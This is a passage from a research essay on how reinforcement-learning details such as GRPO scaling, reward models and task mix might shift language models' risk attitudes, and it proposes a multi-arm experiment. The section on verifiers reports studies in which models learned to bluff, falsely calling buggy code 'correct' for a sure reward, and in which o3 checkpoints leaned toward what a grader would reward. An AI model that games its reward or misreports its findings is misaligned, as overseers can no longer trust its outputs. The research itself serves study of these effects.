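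That improvement could reflect a better match to people's attitudes or just more consistent choices among losses. It is also unclear where the correct attitude for a persona should come from. The ChatGPT models that Song and colleagues used to simulate survey respondents were too risk averse, so a model's own portrayal of a cautious retiree would be a poor training target.

### Measuring a reward model's risk attitude

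Besides the language model, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to score answers to the gambles. It scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively risk-averse reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. The best language models achieved only 70%, but they had to produce answers, which is harder than scoring finished ones. The reasoning in the rejected answers is based on a different goal, so the reward model may recognize the right kind of reasoning without checking which lottery is better.

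That reward model was built to favor risk aversion. Developers would also want to know whether an ordinary reward model, trained on people's general preferences, has accidentally learned a risk attitude. Since a reward model scores answers rather than choosing between gambles, researchers can have it score two matched answers to the same prompt, one that takes the sure amount and one that takes the gamble. Both answers should be the same length and give the same correct expected values.

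Suppose the gamble is a 50% chance of $100. As the sure amount rises from $20 to $50, an imaginary reward model gives these scores:

| Sure amount | Score of the sure answer minus score of the gamble answer |
|---|---|
| $20 | −0.9 |
| $30 | −0.3 |
| $40 | +0.3 |
| $50 | +0.9 |

The difference is zero at $35, the reward model's certainty equivalent. It grows by 0.06 per dollar, and this rate corresponds to decisiveness. Under the usual assumption about reward models, a difference of 0.3 predicts that people would prefer the sure answer 57% of the time. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so this test avoids the sampling noise that affects a language model's choices.

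The main difficulty is that people who compare answers may like cautious language more than cautious choices. To separate the two, researchers can write each choice in both styles. For the sure $40, the imaginary scores might be:

| Choice | Cautious wording | Bold wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $40 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Gamble | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Choosing the sure option adds 0.3 points here, and cautious wording adds 0.8. A researcher who compared only a cautiously worded sure answer with a boldly worded gamble would find a difference of 1.1 and greatly overestimate the reward model's risk aversion. Scoring an answer that declines to choose would also help, by showing whether the reward model scores refusals higher. Adding a persona to the prompt would test whether it scores caution higher for every user or only for cautious ones.

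### From the reward model to the language model

In reinforcement learning, the language model would answer gamble questions and the reward model would score each answer. The score depends on the text and not on whether the gamble wins, so how often the gamble wins has no effect on training. When two answers differ only in the choice, centering and scaling both favor the one the reward model scores higher. PPO and RLOO would favor the same answer.

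Scaling would still affect how far the language model moves. Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two gives the result for a model that starts out choosing each option half the time, with a penalty strength of 0.04:

| Reward model's preference for the sure answer | Trained model takes the sure amount, centering only | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 56% | 98% |
| 0.3 points | 88% | 98% |

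With scaling, a preference too small for people to notice could become an almost fixed habit. These figures assume that the answers differ only in the choice. Real answers also vary in wording and quality, and if these features moved the scores by a whole point, a difference of 0.02 points would have much less influence.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Zhang and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy but did not use it to train a language model. Thornley and MacAskill include reinforcement learning on lottery choices among several proposals but report no results.

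Some published work on reinforcement learning uses "risk-averse" in another sense. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to maximize its average reward over the worst cases rather than over all cases, so that it does better on prompts that tend to produce bad answers. The method earned higher average rewards than the alternatives on the least favorable prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea so that a user can set the level of risk aversion after training. In both papers, the risk is that the model writes something harmful, so a model could become very reliable in this sense and still prefer a coin flip for $100 to a sure $40.

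Thornley and MacAskill also propose a method that would work with any reinforcement learning task. Developers would pay the AI according to its reward, instead of rewarding risk-averse choices, and would choose a payment rule that makes the target utility of the payment rise linearly with the reward. One such rule pays $391 for a reward of 1, $67 for a reward of 0.5 and nothing for a reward of 0. A strategy with a 45% chance of earning a reward of 1, and otherwise 0, then has an expected payment of $176, well above the $67 paid for a sure reward of 0.5. But its expected reward is 0.45, so training would favor the sure 0.5, as the target agent would. This match depends on training that follows expected reward. GRPO with scaling doesn't always follow it, so it could teach the AI a different risk attitude from the one the payments were designed for.

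## How the choice of training tasks could carry over to gambles

Most reinforcement learning runs train models on mathematics, code or conversation and include no lotteries. A change in risk attitude would therefore have to carry over from those tasks to a choice such as a sure $40 or a coin flip for $100. Narrow training can change a model's choices on other tasks, but it is less clear which habits spread and how far.

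### A game that made a model more selfish

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If the opponent keeps cooperating, defecting earns 2 extra points per round. The researchers rewarded the model for its own payoff against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect.

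The model then took three tests that were not part of its training. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. The Social Value Orientation test offers choices between ways of dividing money with another person, and the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire covers self-regard and competitiveness. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before training. The abstract gives the direction of this change but no effect sizes, so we can't use it to estimate how large a shift in risk attitude to expect.

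The result makes a shift in risk preferences more plausible, because choices about money changed without any training on the tests that measured them, but it doesn't demonstrate one. The game and the two money tests all involve how much the model takes for itself and leaves for someone else, so the habit only had to carry over to similar choices. Dividing a fixed sum also involves no chance. A model that has learned to take as much as possible might choose the coin flip for $100 because it is worth more on average, which would be risk neutral, or because $100 is the largest prize available, which would be risk seeking.

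Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI study whether reinforcement learning on good behavior generalizes in a similar way. Their training situations cover health, science and education, and the traits they train include risk awareness. Risk awareness differs from risk aversion, since noticing more dangers changes what a model believes about the odds.

### Which habits spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward replaces reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's answers sound bold, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.4. The covariance between boldness and reward is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5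 = 0.05. Because it is positive, boldness should become more common, even if the verifier checks only the final number.

The researchers used GRPO to train a simple table of action probabilities. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

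In a table like this, training without any gambles could never change how often a model gambles. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. The habits most likely to carry over are those the model uses on ordinary tasks, such as guessing when unsure, calculating expected values or committing firmly to one answer.

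*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides evidence about firm commitment. Its models play games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works, but using a hammer is sometimes better. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between the two. Training on outcomes moved them toward the better choice and closed 74–95% of the reward gap between the original model and the best possible policy. But when the models had rarely switched to the hammer, training cut the probability of switching by a quarter to a half. A gamble that a model hardly ever tries could become rarer in the same way. Centered rewards can favor the gamble only when the model samples it, and meanwhile other prompts may keep reinforcing the sure option.

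The variety of tasks may matter too. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning wins out if the tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. Calculating expected value also works in many environments, so if the prediction is right, varied tasks might move a model toward risk neutrality, though neither work tests this.

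Such traits don't spread in every model. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with what researchers had taught them their grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate this on the Olmo 3 checkpoints and found no such effect.

### Guessing as a gamble

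A model that is unsure of an answer faces a gamble if it can also say "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer pays 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining pays 0. If the model is correct with probability p, answering earns p − c × (1 − p) on average. This is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
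| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 89% |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, even an extremely risk-averse agent would guess, so a model that learns to always guess on such tasks hasn't necessarily become risk seeking.

Penalizing wrong answers makes the choice between answering and abstaining informative about risk preferences. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and abstaining scores 0. If the model is 60% confident, answering earns 0.2 on average, so a risk-neutral agent answers, while a sufficiently risk-averse one abstains. Training with centered rewards favors answering in this case. With rewards scaled in groups of two, the confidence threshold for answering would be 50% whatever the penalty, because an answer beats abstaining exactly when it is correct.

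A model may not treat questions and lotteries alike. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with different penalties. In one version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6–42% of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

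The models could evidently reason about the payoffs but often failed to do so while answering a question. Wu and colleagues got better results with separate prompts for the answer, the confidence estimate and the decision. With a penalty of 8 on the science questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05, where 1 is perfect. A researcher who measured risk attitude by how often a model guesses would have missed this reasoning failure and probably called GPT-4o risk seeking.

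### When a verifier teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied honesty in *Honesty Is a Race*, but they trained models on a choice between a sure reward and a risky one. In one task, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b, because the reward function doesn't check that answer. Answering "buggy" earns r only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails, and otherwise earns nothing. When the function is buggy, the model can therefore take a sure reward by falsely answering "correct", or answer honestly and risk getting nothing.

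If the model finds a valid input with probability p, the honest answer is worth p × r on average. One code model had a success rate of 0.735, so with b = 1 the honest answer has the higher expected value only if r is above 1.36. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without scaling, which should favor honesty when p × r exceeds b.

They tested this in seven conditions, including a logic task in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from given rules. No run with p × r above b ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Some runs that started slightly below this threshold also stayed honest, because training raised the success rate. In four logic runs that started with p × r at 95% of b, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which made honesty the better option.

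A control condition removed the chance to improve by rewarding honest answers at random, at the original model's success rate, whether or not they were valid. This effectively made honest answering a lottery with fixed odds. In nine comparisons below the threshold, all nine models trained on the lottery ended up taking the sure reward, while five of the nine trained with the real check stayed honest. Above the threshold, models trained on the lottery kept choosing the gamble. This is good evidence that centering follows expected value in real language models, as the hand calculation predicts. Bottman and Oblomkov also calculate that scaling would lower the threshold on one logic task to r = b, so training would favor the gamble even at some payoffs where it is worth less than the sure reward.

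The mix of prompts mattered as well as the payoffs. Learning to answer "correct" on correct programs also made the model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones. With p × r at 1.25 times b, the code model identified 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. When the researchers trained it on buggy programs alone, with the same payoffs, it identified 92%. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy, although it had judged 80% of them correctly before training. This comparison rests on a single run of each kind, but the difference is large.

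The researchers also measured this carry-over directly, by testing how an update on one prompt changes the answer to another. In one logic task, an update on a problem whose conclusion followed from the rules affected the other kind of problem about as much as an update on that kind itself. But both kinds had the same format and the same two verdicts. Lotteries over money have much less in common with these problems, so the effect on lotteries could be far weaker.

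The abstention condition shows how a penalty for wrong answers can make a model extremely cautious. The model answered about 70% of school-level mathematics problems correctly when it tried. With a penalty of about 9, the threshold for answering is 90% confidence, and after training the model answered at most 3% of the problems. It had probably been more than 90% sure of many of them, so a model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those. With a penalty of about 3, the threshold is 75%, and the model kept answering. The model trained with the larger penalty might look extremely risk averse, even though it was trained to maximize average reward.

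The model's stated answers might also be poor evidence of what it represents internally. In the logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activations could still distinguish the two kinds of problem in all ten models that had learned to bluff. Given a random problem of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly 92–99% of the time. A tester who relied on these models' verdicts would therefore underestimate how much information about the problem type they retained.

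Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of their thresholds depend on one run at each end. They measured verdicts and abstentions, not choices between sums of money.

### Scaling changes which prompts count

Developers choose the training prompts, but scaling changes how much each one counts. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* shows that GRPO approximately maximizes the average of

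arcsin(√p)

over the prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt. Without scaling, it maximizes the average of p itself. On a single prompt, both are highest when every answer is correct. When prompts compete for the same weights, however, the two can favor different habits.

The slope of the arcsine curve at success rate p is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an extra percentage point of success counts most on very hard and very easy prompts. Small groups weaken this effect because they often contain only wrong answers or only correct ones, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The table gives the weight of an extra point relative to a prompt with 50% success, averaged over all groups, including those from which the model learns nothing.

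| Success rate | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Groups of 8 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 20% or 80% | 1.25 | 1.14 | 17% |
| 5% or 95% | 2.29 | 1.33 | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 5.03 | 1.41 | 92% |

Bay and Yearick estimate the effect on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. In the large-group limit, scaling raises the share of the training signal that comes from extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would provide no training signal.

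This reweighting could make a model take long shots habitually. Suppose bold guesses raise a model's success rate from 5% to 8% on hard problems but lower it from 50% to 46% on medium ones, and the training set has equal numbers of both. Average accuracy falls, so GRPO without scaling discourages bold guesses. With scaling and very large groups, the gain on hard problems counts for about 1.5 times as much as the loss on medium ones, so training encourages bold guesses. With groups of eight, the gain and the loss almost cancel out.

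The direction of any shift in risk preference depends on the training tasks. If caution brought a similar gain on very easy problems, scaling would give it the same extra weight. To predict the shift, a researcher would need to know which habits help at each level of difficulty and whether those habits carry over to lotteries.

### Seeking risk over rewards

Some developers make the training objective risk seeking on purpose. Ordinary training often makes a model repeat a few familiar solutions, which helps when it gets one attempt but not when it gets many. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, therefore replace the average reward with

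(1/ρ) × ln E[e^(ρ × reward)]

where E is the average over the model's answers. When ρ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As ρ grows, it approaches the highest reward that any answer earns. Their version of GRPO omits scaling and uses this advantage:

advantage = (1/ρ) × (e^(ρ × reward) / group mean of e^(ρ × reward) − 1)

For example, if one of four answers is correct and ρ = 2, the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.92, compared with 0.75 from centering alone. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets 0.14 instead of 0.25. The method therefore gives more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones, whereas scaling gives more weight to both. With very large groups, compared with a one-percentage-point gain in success rate at 50%, the same gain counts 3.2 times as much at 5% and 0.6 times as much at 95%.

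Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice among 100 actions. The model initially strongly preferred an action with a reward of 0.6, although another had a reward of 1. It stayed with the first action under ordinary training but found the better one when trained with ρ of at least 4. On six sets of mathematics problems, the method increased the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, without reducing accuracy on a single attempt.

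"Risk" here means variation among the model's own answers. Each of the 100 actions always earns the same reward, and a given solution to a math problem is either right or wrong. The model learns to try unusual solutions, which is different from learning to prefer a lottery with known odds.

If the rewards came from actual lotteries, the same objective would teach risk seeking directly. With ρ = 2, a 30% chance of 1 scores 0.54 and a sure 0.4 scores 0.40, so training with large groups and independent draws would favor the gamble despite its lower expected value. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their language models on mathematics and did not train on lotteries. The work on the arcsine objective consists of proofs, recorded success rates and simulations, and doesn't test lottery choices either. For both methods, it is unknown whether a model trained only on mathematics would give a sure amount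 above or below $40 as equivalent to the coin flip.

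## An experiment that would separate the causes

Nobody seems to have trained a model with and without scaling and then offered both versions gambles with known odds. The experiment proposed here would do that, and would also vary the reward and the training tasks so that researchers could trace a shift in risk attitude to its cause.

### Twelve arms from one checkpoint

An arm is a set of training runs with the same settings. The main arms combine three choices:

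- Scaling is on or off. Every main arm centers its rewards.
- The reward is exact or comes from a reward model. The exact reward is the payoff of the chosen option for a gamble, and a verifier reward for a mathematics problem.
- The training tasks are gambles, mathematics problems or an equal mix of the two.

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 arms. With five runs per arm, the experiment has 60 runs. Each run has its own random seed, the number that fixes the order of prompts and the sampling of answers.

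The design needs every combination because the causes probably interact. For example, scaling can favor the worse option when the reward is a gamble's payoff, but not when every reward is 0 or 1. An experiment that switched scaling on and off only for mathematics could therefore miss the effect.

Every run starts from the same checkpoint, saved after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, such as the one released for Olmo 3 Instruct. The starting model has to give varied answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school-level word problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 0.08% of them, so 99.4% of groups of eight answers contained no correct answer and gave it nothing to learn from. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3% and made about 80% of groups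 useful. Similarly, a model that nearly always takes the sure amount will learn little from gambles, so the starting model should accept the training gambles perhaps 25% to 75% of the time.

Switching off scaling also changes the size of the updates. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, multiplied their centered rewards by 6 to keep the advantages about as large as scaled ones. The unscaled arms need a constant like this for each reward source, because a reward model's scores may cover a much wider range than the payoffs. Hou points out that Adam, the usual optimizer, cancels any constant multiplier on the whole gradient. The constant still matters if training penalizes moving away from the reference model, because it changes the balance between reward and penalty.

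Weng and colleagues also show how much the reward source can matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the reward. Before training, the model scored 57.1% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. It scored 56.1% after training with an off-the-shelf reward model, and 69.2% after training with a reward that combined written criteria, an overall judgment and coded checks.

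### Gambles that set expected value against win frequency

The training gambles should include many in which one option has the higher expected value and the other wins more often. Two examples, with payoffs between 0 and 1, are:

- A 30% chance of 1, or a sure 0.15. The gamble is worth 0.15 more on average but loses 70% of the time.
- A 70% chance of 1, or a sure 0.85. The gamble is worth 0.15 less on average but wins 70% of the time.

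With equal numbers of each kind of gamble, neither rule teaches a general preference for safe or risky options. A model that follows expected value takes the gambles with a 30% chance of winning and refuses those with a 70% chance, while a model that follows win frequency does the opposite. Both gamble half the time overall, so researchers have to report the two kinds of gamble separately to tell the models apart.

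The table gives the average advantage of taking the 30% gamble when half of the group takes it. The signs are reversed for the 70% gamble.

| Group size | Centering only | Scaling, independent draws | Scaling, shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.075 | −0.21 | −0.40 |
| 8 | +0.075 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 16 | +0.075 | +0.15 | −0.40 |

The main arms use a shared draw and groups of eight, a combination for which the two training rules clearly conflict. Ten more arms, trained on gambles alone with exact payoffs, cover the other five combinations of draw type and group size, each with and without scaling. These arms add 50 runs. If scaling causes a shift, the direction of that shift should depend on group size when draws are independent but not when they are shared.

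The experiment needs unscaled arms at each group size because group size can affect learning by itself. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Without scaling, their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy with groups of 4 and 78% with groups of 16.

The code that reads the model's choice should also score an answer that names neither option, or both, no higher than the worst possible outcome. If such an answer earned 0, a model facing two losses could avoid both by giving an unusable answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty verifiers, concludes that errors a model can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones. In one experiment it cites, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy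 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

### Controls

Running the full set of tests several times on the untrained checkpoint shows how much the results vary without training. Four other controls use the mixed tasks, with five runs each, for another 20 runs.

In the imitation control, the starting model answers the training prompts, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on its own high-reward answers. If its choices shift as much as they do under GRPO, imitation is enough to produce the shift. Using the model's own answers keeps the training text similar to the text used in GRPO. Park and colleagues instead compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a script, so their comparison changed the text as well as the algorithm. On puzzles larger than any in the training set, the GRPO model found a solution within 32 attempts 68% of the time. The model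 trained on the script's answers did so 33% of the time, or 4% if the script had put random failed attempts before each solution.

Selecting the high-reward answers can also introduce a bias toward gambling. Suppose four of eight answers take the 70% gamble, with independent draws, and the researchers keep the answer with the highest payoff. At least one gamble wins in 99% of groups, so the model would almost always be trained to imitate gambling, even though the sure 0.85 has the higher expected value. For gambles, the control should keep answers that chose the option with the higher expected value.

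The random-reward control gives each answer 1 or 0 by a coin flip, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) does in one of its tests. These rewards contain no information about the options, but they can still change a model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained a mathematics model this way and tracked its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over answers. Entropy fell with clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update, and rose without it. For a choice between two options without clipping, their theory predicts that entropy tends to fall if the model picks one option between about 18% and 82% of the time, and to rise if its choices are more lopsided. A model could therefore become more decisive about gambles without learning anything about them. One run might drift toward the sure amount and another toward the gamble, so this control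 also shows how much runs can differ by chance alone.

Random rewards can improve calculation too. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. But Chen and colleagues found gains in a distilled Llama model and argue that stronger models benefit more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that some random updates reinforce useful behavior the starting model can already produce. Because the effect depends on the model, researchers should repeat any important result on a second model family.

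Another control replaces the group mean with a learned value function and leaves scaling off. The value function should predict the reward from the prompt alone, and everything else should match the unscaled mixed arm. Switching to an ordinary PPO setup would change too much. When Park and colleagues switched to PPO, with one seed per model size, entropy fell much faster than under GRPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model got all 32 attempts right on 76% of puzzles with PPO, compared with 62% with GRPO, though its average accuracy rose only from 83% to 85%. A researcher could mistake this gain in consistency for an effect of the group mean.

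The last control rewards the expected utility of the chosen option under a specified risk-averse utility function, so the correct certainty equivalents are known in advance. If the tests don't detect this deliberate shift in risk preferences, a null result in the other arms is only weak evidence that their risk preferences stayed the same.

### Comparison at equal reward and equal distance

Comparing scaled and unscaled models after the same number of steps is not enough, because removing scaling can change what a model learns. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. It earned one reward, from −3 to 3, for the correct call and another, 0 or 1, for the required format. The averages over five runs were:

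| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without scaling | 29.3% | 0% |

Removing scaling hardly changed accuracy, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that when all the answers in a group earn the same correctness reward and differ only in format, scaling turns that small difference into full-sized advantages.

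In other experiments, removing scaling sometimes helped. Park and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy without scaling and 60% with it, while their 3-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. In a diagnostic run by Weng and colleagues, the model improved faster without scaling. Of the four GRPO variants Hou tried, the one without scaling did best, but its lead was about as large as the difference between two runs of the same variant. Two models trained for the same number of steps may therefore have learned very different amounts.

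One remedy is to compare checkpoints that earn equal reward on a fixed test. The test can't use gambles where expected value and win frequency favor different options, because choices on those gambles are the outcome under study. Mathematics accuracy works for the arms trained on mathematics. For the gambles-only arms, researchers can use gambles where both measures favor the same option, such as a 60% chance of 1 against a sure 0.3. The same grader has to score every arm. Hou at first validated each model with its own training reward, which made a model rewarded only for format appear to have near-perfect accuracy.

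Researchers can also compare checkpoints at equal distance from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the starting model's, over answers from the trained model. For example, if a model used to gamble half the time and now gambles 80% of the time, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

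Every arm should use the same prompts for this measurement, including ordinary requests as well as gambles and mathematics. If a scaled model moves 0.19 in 80 steps and an unscaled model takes 160 steps to move as far, researchers would compare those two checkpoints.

Matching models on distance or reward is imperfect, because models at the same distance may have moved in different directions and models with equal reward may have reached it through different behavior. A scaling effect that appears in all three comparisons, at equal steps, equal reward and equal distance, would be much more convincing than one that appears in only one.

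### What to test, and when

The tests should include:

- price lists for gains and losses, with sure amounts on both sides of the likely certainty equivalent;
- gambles on which expected value and win frequency disagree, and others on which they agree;
- mirrored and translated pairs, plus versions that first give the model $40 and then offer a gamble;
- requests for expected values in separate conversations, and choices with the expected values printed;
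- events without stated odds, for which the model gives a probability in one conversation and receives both sides of a bet in another.

Each choice should appear with the options in both orders, in several wordings, and with and without written reasoning.

The test gambles should differ from the training gambles in more than their specific numbers. Park and colleagues did this with puzzles by holding out the pattern A/B + C, along with 14 longer patterns that contained it or reduced to it. Training could use one-prize gambles with chances between 20% and 80%, leaving two-prize gambles, more extreme chances and payoffs in other units for the tests. Training should also leave out some mirrored losses.

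Answer format could also explain an apparent shift in risk preferences. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of reinforcement learning's gain on unfamiliar tasks comes from answer format. It notes that when a multiple-choice answer isn't already a letter, the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math searches the text for one. This code could therefore count a response as a choice when a stricter parser would mark it invalid. Researchers should score all answers both ways and report how many are unusable in each arm.

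Researchers should also check the model's calculations as well as its choices. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) finds that GRPO can reinforce lucky guesses, most directly on tasks with few possible answers. A gamble with two options is such a task, and a model that miscalculates but wins the gamble still earns the full payoff.

A reasonable schedule would save checkpoints after 0, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 steps. Early checkpoints matter because models can change quickly. In Hou's longest run, entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps and then stayed there. One seed's accuracy peaked at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower.

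### Estimating attitude, decisiveness and belief separately

For each run, researchers would first measure the probabilities the model believes, then fit its choices with

log-odds of gambling = s × (U_gamble − U_sure) + w × M + b

Here U is expected utility under the believed probabilities. M is the believed chance that the gamble pays more than the sure amount, minus the chance that it pays less. The term b covers habits such as favoring the first option. The parameter s measures decisiveness, and w measures how much win frequency matters beyond utility.

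A convenient utility function is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α

where α measures risk aversion. This is constant absolute risk aversion, rescaled so that the slope at zero is 1 whatever the value of α. Without the rescaling, a change in α would also change the size of the utility differences, and the fit could report it as a change in s. Because greater decisiveness could raise s and w together, the ratio w/s is a better measure of the model's reliance on win frequency than w alone.

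Researchers should interpret α only if the fit predicts held-out choices well. For losses and mixed gambles, they should also fit a version with a reference point and check whether it predicts better.

Naming one main outcome before training starts would help, because with 100 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance even if training changed nothing. A good candidate is the share of held-out conflict gambles on which the model picks the option with the higher expected value.

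### How many runs are enough

Suppose runs in the same arm truly differ with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two arms with five runs each is then

3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 1.9 points

Asking each model more questions can't reduce this figure, because it comes from differences between runs, but asking too few adds sampling error. With 400 independent choices per model, each run's rate has a sampling error of up to 2.5 points, which raises the standard error of the difference to about 2.5. With 2,500 choices, that standard error is 2.0, so there is little reason to ask more.

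Five runs per arm would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 18 runs per arm.

The 12-arm design can estimate the effect of scaling more precisely by averaging across arms. Comparing all 30 scaled runs with all 30 unscaled runs gives a standard error of 0.8 points. But the average could understate an effect that occurs in only some settings. If scaling shifts choices by 12 points in the two exact-reward settings that include gambles and has no effect in the other four, the average shift is only 4 points. In the gambles-only arms, the difference between scaling's effect with exact payoffs and its effect with a reward model has a standard error of 2.7 points.

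The 3-point figure is an assumption that a pilot would have to check. In Hou's comparison of GRPO variants, two seeds of the same variant differed in accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points, but with a prompt that rarely produced correct answers, one seed reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%. Risk attitudes could vary more than accuracy because small differences early in training can push runs in opposite directions. If three runs end up always gambling and two never do, the average of 60% describes none of them, so researchers should plot every run.

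The experiment needs a rule for handling failed runs, chosen in advance. Park and colleagues discarded unstable runs, which left two of three seeds for each of their smaller models. Gupta and Joshi describe a setup in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed. If scaling makes training fail more often, dropping the failed runs would hide part of its effect, so the main analysis should include them.

### What each cause should look like

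The table gives the pattern that each cause should produce if it acts alone.

| Cause | Where the shift appears | What changes | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | exact payoffs from gambles, scaling on | more choices of the option that wins more often | with independent draws, it reverses as groups grow |
| Reward model | reward-model arms, with or without scaling | certainty equivalents move toward the reward model's | a reward model with a different certainty equivalent moves them elsewhere |
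| Supervised data | imitation control | choices move toward those in the examples | different examples produce a different shift |
| Task mix | arms that share a reward source and scaling but not tasks | a habit from the tasks, such as guessing, carries over | changing the penalty for wrong answers changes the shift |
| Better calculation | probably the mathematics arms most | more choices of the higher expected value, whether safe or risky | it disappears with expected values printed |
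| Overconfidence | scaled training on uncertain events | more extreme believed probabilities | it disappears when the fit uses those probabilities |

The 12 main arms may not produce overconfidence, because their gambles come with stated odds. A proper test would need two more arms, one with scaling and one without, in which the model has to estimate the odds itself.

Some results would remain ambiguous. If every trained arm shifts by the same amount, including the random-reward control, the cause could be the prompt format or further training of any kind. If scaled and unscaled models differ after the same number of training steps but not at the same distance from the starting model, scaling may only have made the model change faster.

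If risk preferences shifted in both the unscaled GRPO arms and the value-function control, the cause would also be hard to identify. It could be subtracting an expected reward or reinforcement learning in general, since all these arms subtract a baseline. An arm with no baseline would help separate the two explanations, though its noisier updates would probably require more runs.

If risk preferences in the mathematics-only arms shift with scaling but not without it, that would suggest that a habit carried over from very easy or very hard problems, which scaling gives extra weight, but it would not show which habit it was. If preferences don't shift in either case, the habits may not carry over to gambles, or 320 training steps may be too few.

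Finally, scaling could make models in the reward-model arms so decisive that they take the sure amount on every row of a price list. Such a model may have become extremely risk averse, or it may have learned to prefer the word "sure". Adding rows with very small sure amounts and rewriting both options in neutral language would help distinguish these explanations.

### A smaller version

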